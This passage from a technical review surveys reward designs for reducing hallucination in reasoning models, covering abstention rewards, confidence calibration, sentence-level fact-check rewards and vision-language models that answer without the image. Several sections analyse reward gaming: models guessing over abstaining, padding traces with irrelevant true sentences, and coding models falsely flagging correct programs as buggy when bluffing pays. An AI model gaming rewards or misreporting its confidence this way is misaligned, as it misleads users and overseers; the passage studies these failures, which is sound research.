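So a small change to the training data restored far more refusal than training had removed, with little loss of accuracy on most of the answerable sets. The larger drops on AMC 2023 were measured on only 40 problems, though Shi and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each. The smallest model needed a larger share of the new data, and its average refusal rate reached about 90% with a 30% mix. But with a 50% mix, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

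The 99% score on SelfAware should be treated with some caution. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models refused unanswerable factual questions, but not whether they still answered ordinary ones. All the answerable test sets were mathematical or scientific, so a model that had learned to refuse anything unlike a maths problem would also score 99%.

Some of the training data was also wrong. Shi and colleagues reviewed 300 of o3-mini's alterations and found that 87% were correct, so for a minority of the supposedly unanswerable problems, training may have rewarded the model for refusing something it could have solved.

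The reward in this study trains the model to recognize when a problem is missing a condition, but not to recognize when the model itself doesn't know the answer. If a problem has an answer but is too hard for the model, "I don't know" still earns 0, and guessing still earns more on average.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A three-valued reward covers both cases because it doesn't depend on whether the question has an answer. The checker must detect abstentions, but nobody has to judge the reasoning steps.

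*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and otherwise used ordinary GRPO. The penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%. Suppose two of the six failures in the triangle example had been abstentions, leaving two right answers and four wrong ones. The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the right answers get an advantage of +1.51, the abstentions +0.30 and the wrong answers −0.90. If four answers had been right and two wrong, the abstentions would have got −0.30 instead.

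An abstention therefore gets a positive advantage when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and a negative advantage when it contains fewer. The estimate of how likely the model is to be right comes from its own attempts, so it updates as the model improves. Wei and colleagues also tried a fixed estimate. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question, then gave +1 for abstaining on questions the model had never got right. Adding this to the three-valued reward didn't help, probably because the list of those questions went out of date as the model learned.

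Training used CRAG, a set of factual questions, and testing used CRAG and three similar sets. In some runs the model also received retrieved documents that might contain the answer. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two-valued reward gave an abstention the same score as a wrong answer.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
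| No documents, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Documents, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Documents, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the two-valued reward eliminated abstentions and raised both accuracy and errors, as the theory predicts. With the three-valued reward, accuracy was 5.7 points lower, but the error rate was 42.8 points lower. When the model did answer, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 37% under the two-valued reward. The three-valued reward is better for most purposes, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the two-valued one.

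A much smaller reward for refusing can also have a large effect. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is above 10%. They made a quarter of the mathematics problems unanswerable, and also trained on longer answers with a separate reward. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 41.2% while its error rate fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. It presumably declined to answer the remaining 40%.

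On SimpleQA, which is much harder, the same model's errors fell from 70.6% to 5.0% of questions after training and its right answers from 2.7% to 0.7%, so it declined about 94% of the questions. This high rate roughly fits the 10% threshold, since fewer than 4% of the answers it attempted were right before training and about 12% were afterwards.

When Wang and colleagues checked a summary of the model's reasoning as well as the final answer, these short-answer errors did not fall any further. On TriviaQA, the error rate was 28.9% with the check and 18.8% without it, although accuracy was higher with the check, at 45.4%.

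The models learned to refuse much faster than they learned to answer correctly. In one run, the error rate fell steeply in the first 40 steps, and accuracy rose substantially only after the error rate had levelled off. A developer who stopped training early might therefore get a model that refused more often but was little more accurate than before.

### How much refusal is too much

Teaching a model to refuse by imitation can make it refuse almost everything, which reduces errors but leaves the model almost useless. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to copy the right answer to questions it has answered correctly and "I don't know" for questions it has always got wrong. After training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-valued reward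 got 84.6% right and 12.7% wrong, and abstained on 2.7%.

Outcome rewards can also produce too much refusal if abstaining pays too well. Wei and colleagues varied the payment while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
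| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best and that +0.5 encourages excessive abstention. They measure success as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is exactly what the model trained with 0 was rewarded for. How much abstention is too much depends on how much an error harms the user. If each abstention were worth half a point, as it might be where errors do serious harm, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

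Refusal rewards may also affect unrelated skills, though the evidence is mixed. After Wang and colleagues trained models with these rewards, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 62.5% to 55.0%, while MiMo-7B's rose from 49.2% to 66.6%. They suspect that their training data was worse than Qwen3's original training data, which would mean that the refusals didn't cause the drop.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

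A fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model, but a pub quiz and a question about drug doses call for different ones. An alternative is to have the model state how confident it is and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method they call RLCR. After its reasoning, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

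R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. It is small when the stated confidence is close to the outcome.

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right:

- If it states 40%, it earns 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 when right and −0.16 when wrong, for an average of 0.16.
- If it states 100%, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of −0.20.
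- If it states 0%, it earns 0 either way.

The expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the true probability that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, which makes the second term zero. At that point, the expected reward is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore has no reason to sacrifice accuracy for calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual success.

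With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes that incentive, but it can return if the Brier score is replaced with the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, would then earn about −0.27 on average, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove their result for suitable scores with a bounded penalty, and the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

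The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from many of the questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers with similar stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. Separate runs used mathematics problems.

| Training set and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
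|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths, outcome reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary outcome training almost exactly on the training tasks and greatly improved calibration. Outcome training improved calibration on those tasks but made it worse on unfamiliar ones.

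The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, because the outcome-trained model was not trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline was a second model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the outcome-trained model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on maths, close to RLCR's, and on maths it was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's main advantage is that it needs only one model. After training on HotpotQA, it was also slightly better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, with an error of 0.21 against 0.24.

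An error of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, so its confidences added up to more than 100%. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. They suggest that it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly for users who ignore warnings. A developer could hide any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold, and could set that threshold at 50% for the quiz and 95% for the drug doses without retraining the model.

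## Whether outcome training increases factual errors, and rewards that check each claim

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can stop it from guessing, but the facts it states in its reasoning still go unchecked. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (NeurIPS 2025), Li and Ng argue that outcome rewards make those facts less reliable. As a remedy, they propose a reward that compares each sentence of the reasoning trace with evidence. The claim and the remedy need separate tests, because rewarding true statements could help even if outcome training had done no harm.

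### The benchmark scores

Li and Ng compared models that reason at length with similar models that don't, using three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. On both, the model writes an answer and a second model judges whether it is truthful. On HaluEval-QA, the model sees 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers, and has to pick the correct one. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

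| Model | Type | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat model | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | Chat model | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | Reasoning model | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model | 23.2 | 29.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat model | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trained to imitate R1 | 19.7 | 33.5 | 26.9 |
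| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Trained to imitate R1 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

R1 scored 8 to 19 points below V3 on every test. This fits Li and Ng's claim, but reinforcement learning is not the only difference between the models. DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, and R1's training included imitating written-out reasoning as well as rewards for right answers.

The distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on 800,000 samples of R1's output, score lowest. Li and Ng include them because they reason in a similar style. But the distilled models learned that style by imitation, without a reward, so their scores are not evidence about what an outcome reward does.

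OpenAI's models are another exception to the pattern. OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, yet o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests. The two models probably differ in other respects too, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning made o1 more truthful.

The HaluEval-QA scores may also partly reflect formatting failures. Random guessing would score about 50, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6. To choose the false answer 88% of the time, it would have to be very good at telling the two answers apart. More likely, many of its responses contained no answer that the scoring program could match. If the model guessed at random whenever it gave a usable answer, a score of 11.6 would mean that only 23% of its responses were usable. Li and Ng required the final answer to appear between two tags, so a response that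 rambled on or omitted the tags would fail even if its reasoning had reached the right answer.

Li and Ng also read 200 responses to HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors followed a mistake in the reasoning. In the next largest group, the reasoning was right but the final answer was wrong. In others, R1 reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. A few responses were incomplete or didn't match the reference answer. Li and Ng suspect that the outcome reward causes these errors, since it doesn't score the reasoning. But a model that writes out its reasoning will usually write something false before a wrong answer, however it learned to reason.

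### What the three theorems establish

Li and Ng offer three theorems to explain why outcome rewards would cause hallucination. The first concerns the gradient, the change to the weights that one sampled response suggests. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a right answer contributes a gradient g and a wrong answer contributes nothing. If the model is right with probability p, the average gradient is pg, and its variance is

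p(1 − p) × ‖g‖²

Li and Ng conclude that the variance is extremely high when p is small. But p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p falls. What grows is the noise relative to the average update, √((1 − p)/p):

| Chance of a right answer | Variance (with ‖g‖ = 1) | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 9.9 |

Training on very hard questions is slow and erratic because most samples don't change the model and a rare success changes it a lot. Averaging over a group of 16 responses cuts the relative noise to a quarter. More importantly, this noise doesn't push the model towards false statements in particular.

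The second theorem is about entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses. Li and Ng argue that outcome rewards force entropy to stay high, and that high entropy makes hallucination more likely. But their proof assumes that the model keeps exploring, with every unexplored response keeping a probability of at least some small ε. Entropy can't fall to zero under that assumption, but the reward itself doesn't require exploration. A model that always gives the same correct response earns the maximum reward with an entropy of zero.

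Entropy also doesn't show whether an answer is true. A model can have high entropy because it words a true answer in many different ways, and a model that always gives the same wrong date has zero entropy.

Li and Ng's third theorem is correct. If a policy is certain of a wrong answer, it never earns a reward, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change it. GRPO has the same weakness when every response in a group fails. But the theorem assumes the model is already certain of the falsehood, so it explains how outcome training can fail to correct a false belief, not how it would create one. It is also hard to reconcile with the second theorem, which attributes hallucination to too much randomness rather than too little. Both could happen on different questions, but Li and Ng don't show which one accounts for the scores.

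All three proofs distinguish responses only by whether the final answer is right. They would still hold if someone replaced every false statement in the traces with a true one and kept the answers the same, so they can't explain why training would favour unsound steps over sound ones. Wen and colleagues' theorem has gaps too, but it at least depends on how often each kind of reasoning reaches the right answer.

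A more useful theory would predict when training leads to false claims. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, test such a prediction for a narrower failure. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" earns a reward of b without any check, even if the program has a bug. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input that makes the program fail, which it does with probability p. They predict that the model will stay honest when pr is greater than b. One coding model found a valid input 73.5% of the time, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

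Across seven settings covering logic puzzles, code and school maths, honesty never collapsed in a run that began with pr/b above 1. Some runs that began slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at earning the honest reward before bluffing became dominant. But when r was raised much further, to pr/b = 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

### A contrary result on factual recall

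Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested how well twelve reasoning models recalled facts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, with no documents to consult. They sorted the models by how developers had trained them. Each row compares a reasoning model with the closest non-reasoning model they could test, and the numbers are the percentages of right answers:

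| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
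| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models with the full training pipeline improved on both tests. The three trained only by reinforcement learning got worse in five of six comparisons, and the average of the two scores fell for all five models trained only by imitation.

The first row compares the same two models as Li and Ng's main example but shows the opposite result, possibly because the tests measure different things. SimpleQA and TriviaQA measure whether a model can recall a fact, and a long trace gives it several chances to do so. TruthfulQA measures whether it avoids common misconceptions. A model could easily improve at one and get worse at the other, so whether R1 "hallucinates more" than V3 depends on the test.

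DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose mathematical reasoning Wen and colleagues found to be sounder after training, got worse at recalling facts. Training on maths problems doesn't reward a model for remembering facts such as who won a prize in 1974, so there is no particular reason for it to retain them.

Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, though, which can fall without the model making more false statements. Some models repeated a thought until they ran out of space and gave no answer. This happened in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's failures on TriviaQA, or just under 10% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, the repetition would explain only about half of its 20-point drop in accuracy. In another 4.3% of its failures, the final answer didn't match the reasoning.

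They also measured calibration by asking each question ten times and treating the most common answer's share of the ten as the model's confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full training, and rose for the models they tested that had only one kind of training. They also tried to estimate each model's uncertainty from its internal activity, but nine of the ten accuracy figures they report for this are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. That looks like a mistake, so the result is best ignored.

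The larger weakness, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge, is that they trained no models themselves. They compared released models that differ in size, data and length of training as well as in the type of training, so their results don't establish that an imitation stage protects a model's factual knowledge.

Wei and colleagues' experiment with abstention is better evidence because only the reward differed between runs. Training on a binary outcome reward made wrong answers less common when the model had documents, but more common when it had none, because it stopped abstaining. Outcome training can therefore increase or reduce factual errors, and at least some of the increase comes from guessing rather than lost knowledge.

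### Current models

The best models of late 2026 are much more reliable on factual questions than those of a year earlier. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scores models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest score on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered. The improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because the testers removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026.

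On the same test, a model can have a high hallucination rate even if it gives few wrong answers overall, because Artificial Analysis defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. Fable 5.2's rate is about 57% (12 out of 21), while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a rate of 4%. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, despite knowing very little, presumably because it declines to answer most questions it doesn't know the answer to.

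Developers' own figures are mixed. Yao and colleagues note that OpenAI found more hallucination in o3 than in o1, its earlier reasoning model. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of errors in real conversations, shows that about 13% of claims were wrong for both o3 and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. In the next generation, 4.5% of claims were wrong for the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, compared with 9.6% for gpt-5-main. gpt-5-thinking also made more correct claims per response (7.2, compared with 5.9).

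The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 4.2%, down from 12.2%. That figure comes from OpenAI and depends on how the company tested the model. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who point out that OpenAI's technical document doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

A newer model can be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

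These comparisons can't isolate the effect of an outcome reward, because developers change many things between models. But they do rule out a strong reading of Li and Ng's title, that training a model to reason with reinforcement learning necessarily makes it less factual.

### Rewarding each supported sentence

Li and Ng's remedy is Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), a version of GRPO that uses evidence in two places. A verifier scores each sentence of the trace +1, 0 or −1 against the evidence, as described earlier, and the reward for a response with N sentences is

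R = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N

Suppose the question is when Australia's parliament moved to the national capital, and the evidence is an encyclopedia article about Canberra. One response contains these four sentences and gives the right answer:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Wait, I need to find the capital first. | 0 |
| The capital is Canberra. | +1 |
| Canberra is on the coast. | −1 |
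| Parliament moved there in 1927. | +1 |

The average is 0.25, so the reward is 1.25. If three other responses receive rewards of 1.75, 0.5 and −0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.85. The usual GRPO formula gives this response an advantage of +0.59, and the others +1.18, −0.29 and −1.47.

Ordinary GRPO would apply +0.59 to every token, including those in the false sentence about the coast. FSPO reverses the sign for a sentence when its score disagrees with the response's advantage, A:

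| Response's advantage | Supported sentence | Neither | Contradicted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | A (more likely) | A (more likely) | −A (less likely) |
| Negative | −A (more likely) | A (less likely) | A (less likely) |
| Zero | 0 (no change) | 0 (no change) | 0 (no change) |

So the sentence about the coast gets −0.59 and the other three get +0.59. A true sentence in a failed response becomes more likely instead of less, which addresses the complaint that outcome rewards penalise correct steps. *FaithRL* similarly aims to penalise unsupported steps while preserving credit for valid parts of a derivation.

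The sizes of these adjustments are odd, though, because they depend on the whole response rather than the sentence. A supported sentence gets the most credit in the worst of the four responses, +1.47, compared with +1.18 in the best and +0.59 in the response above. A false sentence gets −1.18 in the best response but only −0.29 in the one that is slightly below average.

Li and Ng's third theorem describes a model that is stuck because it always gives the same wrong answer. They say FSPO can escape this because supported and contradicted sentences always provide a gradient. This is true if the responses differ in factual accuracy, because their rewards then differ even when every answer is wrong. But if the model also writes the same trace each time, all its rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so reversing the sign of the advantages has no effect.

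### How well it worked

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and supplied those passages to the verifier. They mixed in about 8,500 maths problems, for which they used an ordinary outcome reward. The verifier was HHEM-2.1, an existing model for detecting hallucinations. The scores before and after training were:

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
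|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The gains are large and consistent, but they are measured against the same models before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems could account for most of the rise in maths scores, which was between 23 and 40 points, and for some of the other gains. All three models started below 50 on HaluEval-QA's two-way choice, where guessing would score about 50, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer and put it between the right tags. HaluEval-QA is also a fairly easy test for Li and Ng's models because its questions come from HotpotQA, one of the two sources of their factual training questions.

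A fairer comparison is with plain GRPO on the same data, which Li and Ng ran for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. They also tested a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but didn't reverse any signs. They report that FSPO clearly outperformed both methods on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, but they show the results only as curves. They give no before-and-after figures for plain GRPO, although these would have been the most direct test of their claim that outcome training increases hallucination.

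FSPO's traces were about as long as plain GRPO's and had higher factuality scores, which FSPO rewards. Training on up to 2,000 factual questions improved the HaluEval-QA score, but the results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre, and 8,000 also lowered the maths score.

### Whether the fact check or the refusals did the work

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, use a simpler fact check but report more about what each part of the reward contributes. GPT-4o mini breaks the trace into short factual claims and compares each with the most relevant passages in a knowledge base. A claim scores 1 if the passages support it and 0 if they don't. The total reward is the sum of three parts:

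- format: +1 if the response has the required layout, −1 if not
- answer: +2 if right, +1 for a refusal, −1 if wrong
- facts: the share of claims that the passages support, from 0 to 1

Unlike FSPO, this method gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a false claim lowers the score of the whole response but gets no separate penalty.

The answer part alone encourages a good deal of refusing. A guess with probability p of being right is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which beats the 1 point for refusing only if p is above two-thirds. To see how much the fact check adds, Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different combinations of the three parts. These are the results on 300 SimpleQA questions (the share of right answers is what remains after subtracting the other two):

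| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Format | 2.0% | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and facts | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, but −1 for refusing | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, entirely because the model refused more often. It got about five questions right both before and after training. It hadn't learned any of the missing facts, and nearly all of the answers it still gave were wrong.

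The fact check wasn't responsible for most of that. When Ren and colleagues added it to the format reward, wrong answers rose by almost 7 points. Adding it to the format and answer rewards together lowered them by 3 points, or nine questions out of 300. On a Chinese version of the test, the same addition raised wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. When refusals were penalized as much as wrong answers, the benefit disappeared, even with the fact check still in place. In that run, refusals rose at first, then fell as the model learned to guess.

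The fact check may have improved the model's reasoning. When rewarded only for format and facts, the model scored 47.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 39.4% when rewarded for format alone. On the 2025 AIME it scored 40% instead of 30%, but that is a difference of three problems.

Ren and colleagues also compared KnowRL with TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' three-valued reward, which doesn't check facts. They sampled five responses to each question and averaged the results. The DeepSeek model gave 48.3% wrong answers with KnowRL and 50.7% with TruthRL. The gap was wider for a second model, Skywork-OR1-7B, at 40.2% and 49.1%. Even that gap isn't clearly due to the fact check, because TruthRL encourages a model to answer when its confidence is above 50%, while KnowRL's threshold is about 67%. We would expect the higher threshold alone to produce more refusals and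 fewer errors, and on Skywork, KnowRL also produced fewer right answers.

Sampling alone had a large effect. In the first set of tests, Ren and colleagues made each model give its single most probable response. When they allowed some randomness instead, the untrained DeepSeek model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 62.5%. That drop is about three-quarters as large as the improvement they had attributed to training, so small differences between these methods don't mean much.

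### What the evidence leaves out

Both methods compare a statement with a source, which doesn't establish whether the statement is true. If the source is out of date, a true statement can lose points for contradicting it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses the common distinction between factual hallucination, which conflicts with the world, and faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the material the model was supposed to use.

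More often, the source won't address a claim at all. Li and Ng supplied the passages needed to answer each question, but a long trace can include claims that those passages don't cover. FSPO treats an uncovered sentence as neutral, so the sentence receives the advantage of the whole response. If the final answer is right, training then makes an invented fact in that response more likely, as it would under a plain outcome reward. KnowRL gives an uncovered claim the same 0 as a false one, so it discourages true statements that are missing from the knowledge base. A developer can reduce both errors only by finding better evidence.

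The verifier will also make mistakes, and these matter more when most sentences are true. Li and Ng give no error rate for their verifier, but suppose that 10 of every 100 checkable sentences are false, and that the verifier catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Then 9 of the 17 sentences it flags would be true. FSPO is especially sensitive to wrong flags because it reverses the sign for a flagged sentence in a good response, so training discourages a true statement. In KnowRL, one wrong verdict in a trace with 20 claims changes the reward by 0.05. Ren and colleagues found that KnowRL performed about as well with a different verifier, but two verifiers can make the same mistakes.

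Reasoning traces are harder to check than encyclopedia articles. A sentence such as "It moved there in 1927" can't be checked without the one before it. A verifier that reads one sentence at a time may well mark "Maybe the capital is Sydney" as a contradiction, even if the model was only considering the idea and then rejected it. Penalising such guesses could discourage a model from considering alternatives.

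A model can also raise its score with sentences that are true but irrelevant. If the response about Canberra included four more sentences copied from the article, its average would rise from 0.25 to 0.63 and its reward from 1.25 to 1.63. FSPO would reinforce the copied sentences even if the final answer were wrong, provided the response's advantage wasn't zero. KnowRL has the same weakness. A trace with 6 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.6 for facts, and adding 10 obviously true claims raises that to 0.8. Leaving out the 4 unsupported claims would raise it to 1, so a model could also score well by saying very little.

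Neither study shows much sign of padding. FSPO's traces were no longer than plain GRPO's, though a model could replace useful sentences with irrelevant ones without changing the length. KnowRL's traces became much shorter, which Ren and colleagues interpret as the model no longer speculating about topics outside its knowledge. The model could also have learned to make fewer claims.

Measuring a response's detail and helpfulness would distinguish these explanations better than measuring its length. The 2026 conference paper *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports both for a model trained with automated fact checks. On six tests that require long answers, the model's hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while its answers contained 23% more detail and were no less helpful overall.

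## How vision-language models earn rewards without using the image

A verifier that reads only text can compare a claim about Canberra with an encyclopedia, but a vision-language model's evidence is in the image.

### One reward for two jobs

Answering a question about an image takes perception, which is working out what the image shows, and inference, which is working out what follows from it. Suppose a bar chart gives the sales of three shops, with Ash at 62, Birch at 48 and Cedar at 35. The question asks for the shops in order, from most sales to fewest. One of the model's eight responses is:

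> Ash sold 62, Birch sold 55 and Cedar sold 20. So the order is Ash, Birch, Cedar.

The model has misread two of the three bars, but the ranking is right, so the reward is 1. If three of the eight responses have the right ranking, each gets an advantage of about +1.29 under GRPO, which reinforces the false "55" and "20" along with the rest of the response. Another response might read all three bars correctly but list the shops in reverse, and its correct readings would then get an advantage of −0.77. A reward of 0 doesn't show whether the model misread the chart or reasoned badly from it.

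Accurate reading should still earn more reward over many questions, because a model that misreads bars will get some rankings wrong and most sums wrong. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the link between accurate reading and reward in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*. They had two 2-billion-parameter models write down what an image showed, either the connections in a graph or the starting grid of a sudoku, before solving the puzzle. A program could then mark the transcription separately from the solution. Reward correlated with correct transcription at 0.34 to 0.43, and with correct reasoning from whatever the model had transcribed at 0.65 to 1.00.

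The second range may be too high, because a misread sudoku often has no solution, so the model can't reason correctly from it. But the signal for perception is still weak, because a perfect transcription earns no reward if the model then fails to solve the puzzle. Wu and colleagues measured inference alone by giving the models the correct transcription. Reinforcement learning improved inference more than perception for both models on both puzzles.

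### Answering without the picture

A model can sometimes answer correctly without using the image. The question may state most of the facts, as when a geometry problem gives the angles shown in the diagram. The model can also rely on common associations, such as bananas being yellow, and use the answer options to narrow the possibilities. *Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that gives a square's perimeter as 20 and asks for the area of a shaded parallelogram. Without the image, the model first guessed 12.5, then switched to 25, the correct answer, because 12.5 wasn't an option.

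Leading models will answer questions about an image even when they haven't been given one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. The models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

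The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for these:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance)/(accuracy with image − chance)

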